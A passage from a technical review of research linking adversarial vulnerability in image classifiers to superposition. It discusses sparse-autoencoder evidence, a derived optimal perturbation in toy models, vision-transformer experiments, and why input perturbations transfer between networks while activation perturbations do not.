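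To vary superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. Models trained on rarer features stored more features per dimension and were generally more vulnerable to a one-step gradient attack. However, the rarity of features also changes the inputs under attack, so the models differed in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models with rare features look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active, and so hide part of superposition's effect on vulnerability.

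The second intervention changed robustness by training new models on an equal mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. When features were equally rare, the new models were less vulnerable than the ordinary ones and stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Because both kinds of model saw data with the same rarity, this result does not have the problem of the first intervention.

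Vulnerability also varied with how the models arranged their features. It dropped when they arranged them in opposed pairs, even though that arrangement stores two features per dimension. One likely reason is that each feature then overlaps only one other, and raising either pushes the other's reading below zero, where the ReLU removes the change. The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

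### Inferring superposition in an image classifier

The true features of a real image classifier are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis had to infer superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet ResNet-18 networks. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each set of activations using a few directions from a much larger learned collection. If a network stores more features with more overlap, the autoencoder should make larger reconstruction errors.

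The networks had been adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 or 5. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks when allowed the same number of directions per reconstruction. Gorton and Lewis infer that adversarial training reduced superposition, because they can think of no other change that would lower the error.

Another possible explanation is that adversarial training confines the activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap less. The team standardized each network's activations, but this does not remove differences in the number of dimensions they occupy. They also had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18 directly, so they could not test whether reducing it makes the network more robust.

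They also counted how many autoencoder directions were active for ordinary and perturbed images. In the network's last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack disturbs many overlapping features. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The increase to 351 could also have occurred because an autoencoder may need more directions to represent any activations unlike those it was trained on.

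*Superposition as Lossy Compression* contradicts the link between robustness and reduced superposition. It also uses sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many features a network effectively represents. It reports that adversarial training can increase this number while making the network more robust, depending on task difficulty and network capacity. The number of features therefore does not reliably predict vulnerability. Interference could still contribute to vulnerability if robust networks arrange their features in less harmful ways, but this is harder to test than whether they represent fewer features.

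### Deriving the attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, the pattern of overlaps should determine which perturbation works best. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task where they could calculate the right answer after any perturbation. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network squeezes the input into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes a score for each class:

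h = Wₑx, score of class c = w_c·h.

Suppose an attacker wants to replace the source class s with the target class t. A perturbation δ changes the gap between their scores by

(w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ = [Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)]·δ.

With an L2 budget, this change is largest when δ points along the vector in square brackets. The best change to each input number is therefore proportional to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which that number moves the hidden layer. An input number that is evidence for an unrelated class is still worth changing if its vᵢ overlaps w_t − w_s.

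A network can store four classes, each with one input number xᵢ, in two dimensions. Class 1 points right, class 2 up, class 3 left and class 4 down. The four scores are then x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best perturbation in this example lowers x₁ and x₄ and raises x₂ and x₃, each by 0.06.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
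| Evidence before | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score before | **0.70** | 0.50 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Evidence after | **0.74** | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Score after | 0.58 | **0.62** | −0.58 | −0.62 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the correct answer has not changed, but the network now outputs class 2. Half of the change in the gap between the scores for classes 1 and 2 comes from classes 3 and 4. With four dimensions, the network could give each class its own perpendicular direction, so the scores would equal the evidence and this perturbation would not fool it.

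The formula does not contain x, so in this linear network the same perturbation is the best choice for every class 1 input that the attacker wants classified as class 2. In a deep network, transfer across inputs depends on how similar the Jacobians of different images are.

The example also suggests how the networks in the relabelling experiments could learn from perturbations that work through interference. Perturbations that push inputs from the other three classes toward class 2 always raise the evidence for class 2. On average, the changes in evidence for classes 1 and 3 cancel, while the evidence for class 4 falls. A new network trained on these perturbations could therefore learn to associate evidence for class 2 with the right label, but it could also learn a false association with class 4.

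### How well the prediction holds

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted perturbations with those found by projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had an average cosine similarity of zero.

These high cosines confirm that the attack finds the best direction, but they don't show that overlap makes the network vulnerable. In a linear network, every loss gradient is a combination of the vectors Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s) for different target classes, so a gradient attack can hardly point anywhere else. The formula also gives the best direction when no features overlap.

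Three other tests address that question. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as classes were added. In the third test, the team forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

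In this task, superposition is enough to create adversarial examples. No attacks succeeded without it, partly because the task is so simple. Each class depends on a plain sum, and the only difficulty is fitting the sums into too few dimensions. A model that classifies photographs can make other kinds of errors.

### Similar data, similar arrangements

Elhage and colleagues suggested that perturbations might transfer between models if correlations in the data largely determine how features are arranged. Features that often occur together should not overlap much in a network, because large overlaps between them would cause frequent errors. Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea with seven classes in two dimensions. They trained networks from different random starting weights under three conditions and measured transfer between 45 pairs in each condition. The table gives means and standard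 deviations.

| How evidence for different classes occurs | Arrangement in different networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Varies freely | 5% ± 5 |
| In pairs | Paired classes at right angles, the rest free | 33% ± 18 |
| In a fixed cycle, with neighbouring classes often together | Same order around the circle | 98% ± 11 |

In the four-class example, raising the evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 because the two directions are opposed. In a network that stores classes 1 and 3 in similar directions, the same change would raise the score of class 1 and work against the attack.

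The networks do not need to use the same coordinates. Applying the same rotation Q to every feature direction changes the activations but not the overlaps, because (Qvᵢ)·(Qvⱼ) = vᵢ·vⱼ. The formula therefore gives the same perturbation. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that rotating the weights of their toy model leaves its behaviour unchanged.

However, the experiment cannot distinguish between networks sharing an arrangement of features and networks sharing a function. The score of class i is the sum of (wᵢ·vⱼ)xⱼ over all the inputs, so the overlaps wᵢ·vⱼ between readout weights and feature directions are the coefficients of the network's function. Two networks with the same overlaps compute the same scores for every input, so their gradients align perfectly. The result does show that correlations in the data can lead separately trained networks to learn the same function, including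 its errors, whereas the errors depend on chance when the data lack those correlations.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the readout. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised each class's score, to first order, and how much each class's readout weights overlapped with the difference w_t − w_s. They then correlated the two measurements across classes, leaving out the source and target classes because the attack fixes how those scores should change.

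In one example, a perturbation that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as expected from the overlaps. The table shows the average correlations at an L∞ budget of 2/255. The columns give the width of the narrow layer as a share of the number of classes.

| Dataset | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
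| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A high correlation in two dimensions is partly unavoidable. If ten classes were spaced evenly around a circle and the attack moved the activations in a random direction that favoured the target over the source, the correlation would still average roughly 0.64. The measured correlation for CIFAR-10 in a layer of width 2 was 0.89. The CIFAR-100 result is more impressive, because the measured correlation was 0.61 and the same calculation in 20 dimensions gives only about 0.18.

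The narrow layers also made some networks much less accurate. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.7% with a width of 2 and 89.3% with a width of 10. In ResNet-50 networks, accuracy fell less, but the overlaps still grew as the layer narrowed.

These correlations describe which scores an attack disturbs, not how large a perturbation it needs. Attacks also succeeded in the wider networks where the correlation was only 0.16, since the averages include only successful attacks. Something other than overlap between class directions probably helped make those networks vulnerable.

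To test whether the effect needs an artificial narrow layer, the team also trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with the full 384 dimensions and weight decay, which penalises large weights, ranging from 0.1 to 2.0. As weight decay increased, the number of principal components that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay can therefore produce the same pattern without a bottleneck, but the pattern was weak at the lightest setting.

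Networks trained from different random seeds developed similar overlaps. Their tables of overlaps correlated at 0.80 to 0.99, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. The explanation of transfer requires this similarity, although similar readouts do not guarantee that the earlier layers respond to the same pixel changes.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They expect it to matter most when a network has little capacity for its task, because an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Their image tests cover only overlaps between classes in the readout, where the directions are known. For the broader explanation to hold, the many features in earlier layers would also have to overlap, and those are much harder to identify.

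### Perturbing the input and perturbing the activations

Perturbations can transfer between networks with very different activations, which may seem puzzling if transfer depends on how features are arranged inside a network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by distinguishing a perturbation δ of the input from a perturbation η added directly to the activations.

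They start with a network f(x) = w·Φ(x) and build another with different activations and a matching readout:

Φ′(x) = Q⁻¹Φ(x), w′ = Qᵀw,

where Q is any invertible matrix. After an input perturbation, the new network's output is

w′·Φ′(x + δ) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹Φ(x + δ)) = w·Φ(x + δ).

The two matrices cancel, so the networks compute the same function and every input perturbation has exactly the same effect on both. A perturbation added to the activations skips the step that contains Q⁻¹, so nothing cancels the Q in the readout:

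w′·(Φ′(x) + η) = f(x) + w·(Qη).

In the original network, η changes the output by w·η. With an L2 budget, the best choice is η = εw/‖w‖. The ratio of its effect on the new network to its effect on the original is then

w·(Qw)/‖w‖².

If Q is a rotation, this ratio is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in H dimensions, it averages zero and is as likely to be negative as positive. Its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)), which is 0.035 for 512 dimensions. Fewer than one in 10,000 random rotations would give a ratio of 0.2 or more in either direction.

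Rotating a ReLU network's activations generally changes what it computes, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. But reordering the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the computation. If one network detects ears with unit 7 and another with unit 300, a perturbation added to unit 7 disturbs something else in the second network. A pixel pattern that both networks detect as an ear still activates unit 7 in the first and unit 300 in the second.

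### Ten networks trained from different seeds

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 20 images of one class, they searched for a single perturbation that would make a network output another chosen class. They computed perturbations on one, three, five or seven networks and tested them on networks not used in the search.

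Perturbations of the input fooled the new networks about as often as they fooled the original ones, or slightly less often. Perturbations added to a hidden layer also fooled the networks they were computed on, but they fooled the new ones far less often. Using more networks in the search or a larger budget did not help. The exception was the first layer, where some perturbations transferred partially, perhaps because the networks' activations had not yet diverged much.

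The input perturbations were large, with budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If colour values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10. The high transfer rates are therefore not evidence of how well small perturbations transfer. Pixel and activation attacks with the same numerical budget are also not equally strong, but the contrast between them is still informative because both succeeded on the networks they were computed on.

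In language models, perturbations of internal representations also rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they often transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same model, whose activations were closely aligned.

The proof covers networks that compute identical functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Two networks can also label almost every photograph the same way but label perturbed ones differently. For example, Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one ResNet-18 but not other, separately trained networks of the same design.

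### Alike angles and identical functions

The results of Stevinson and colleagues are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues. Rotating a layer's activations changes the coordinates of every feature but preserves the angles between features. Input perturbations still transfer to the rotated network because its earlier layers produce the rotated activations and its readout is rotated to match. A perturbation copied from the original network's activations to the rotated network's uses the old coordinates, so it usually fails. Activation perturbations therefore need a stronger similarity between networks than the one that helps input perturbations transfer.

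Even the angles between features do not have to match, because Gupta and colleagues' proof holds for any invertible Q, including one that stretches or skews the layer. Suppose one network stores two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reads each feature with the vector it is stored along. Another network stores them along (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and reads them with (1, −1) and (0, 1). Each readout in the second network gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, as in the first, so the two networks compute the same function and every input perturbation has the same effect on both.

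The second network has overlapping directions but no interference, because its readouts compensate. No readouts can fully compensate when there are more features than dimensions. Reading every feature without interference requires the matrix of overlaps between readouts and features to be the identity matrix, whose rank equals the number of features. But the rank of the overlap matrix cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

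Transfer depends on whether the interference has the same pattern in both networks, measured from input to output. Shared feature angles can produce the same pattern, and in the toy model, correlations in the data produced the shared angles. But low similarity between two networks' activations, or between their feature angles, does not show that input perturbations will fail to transfer between them.
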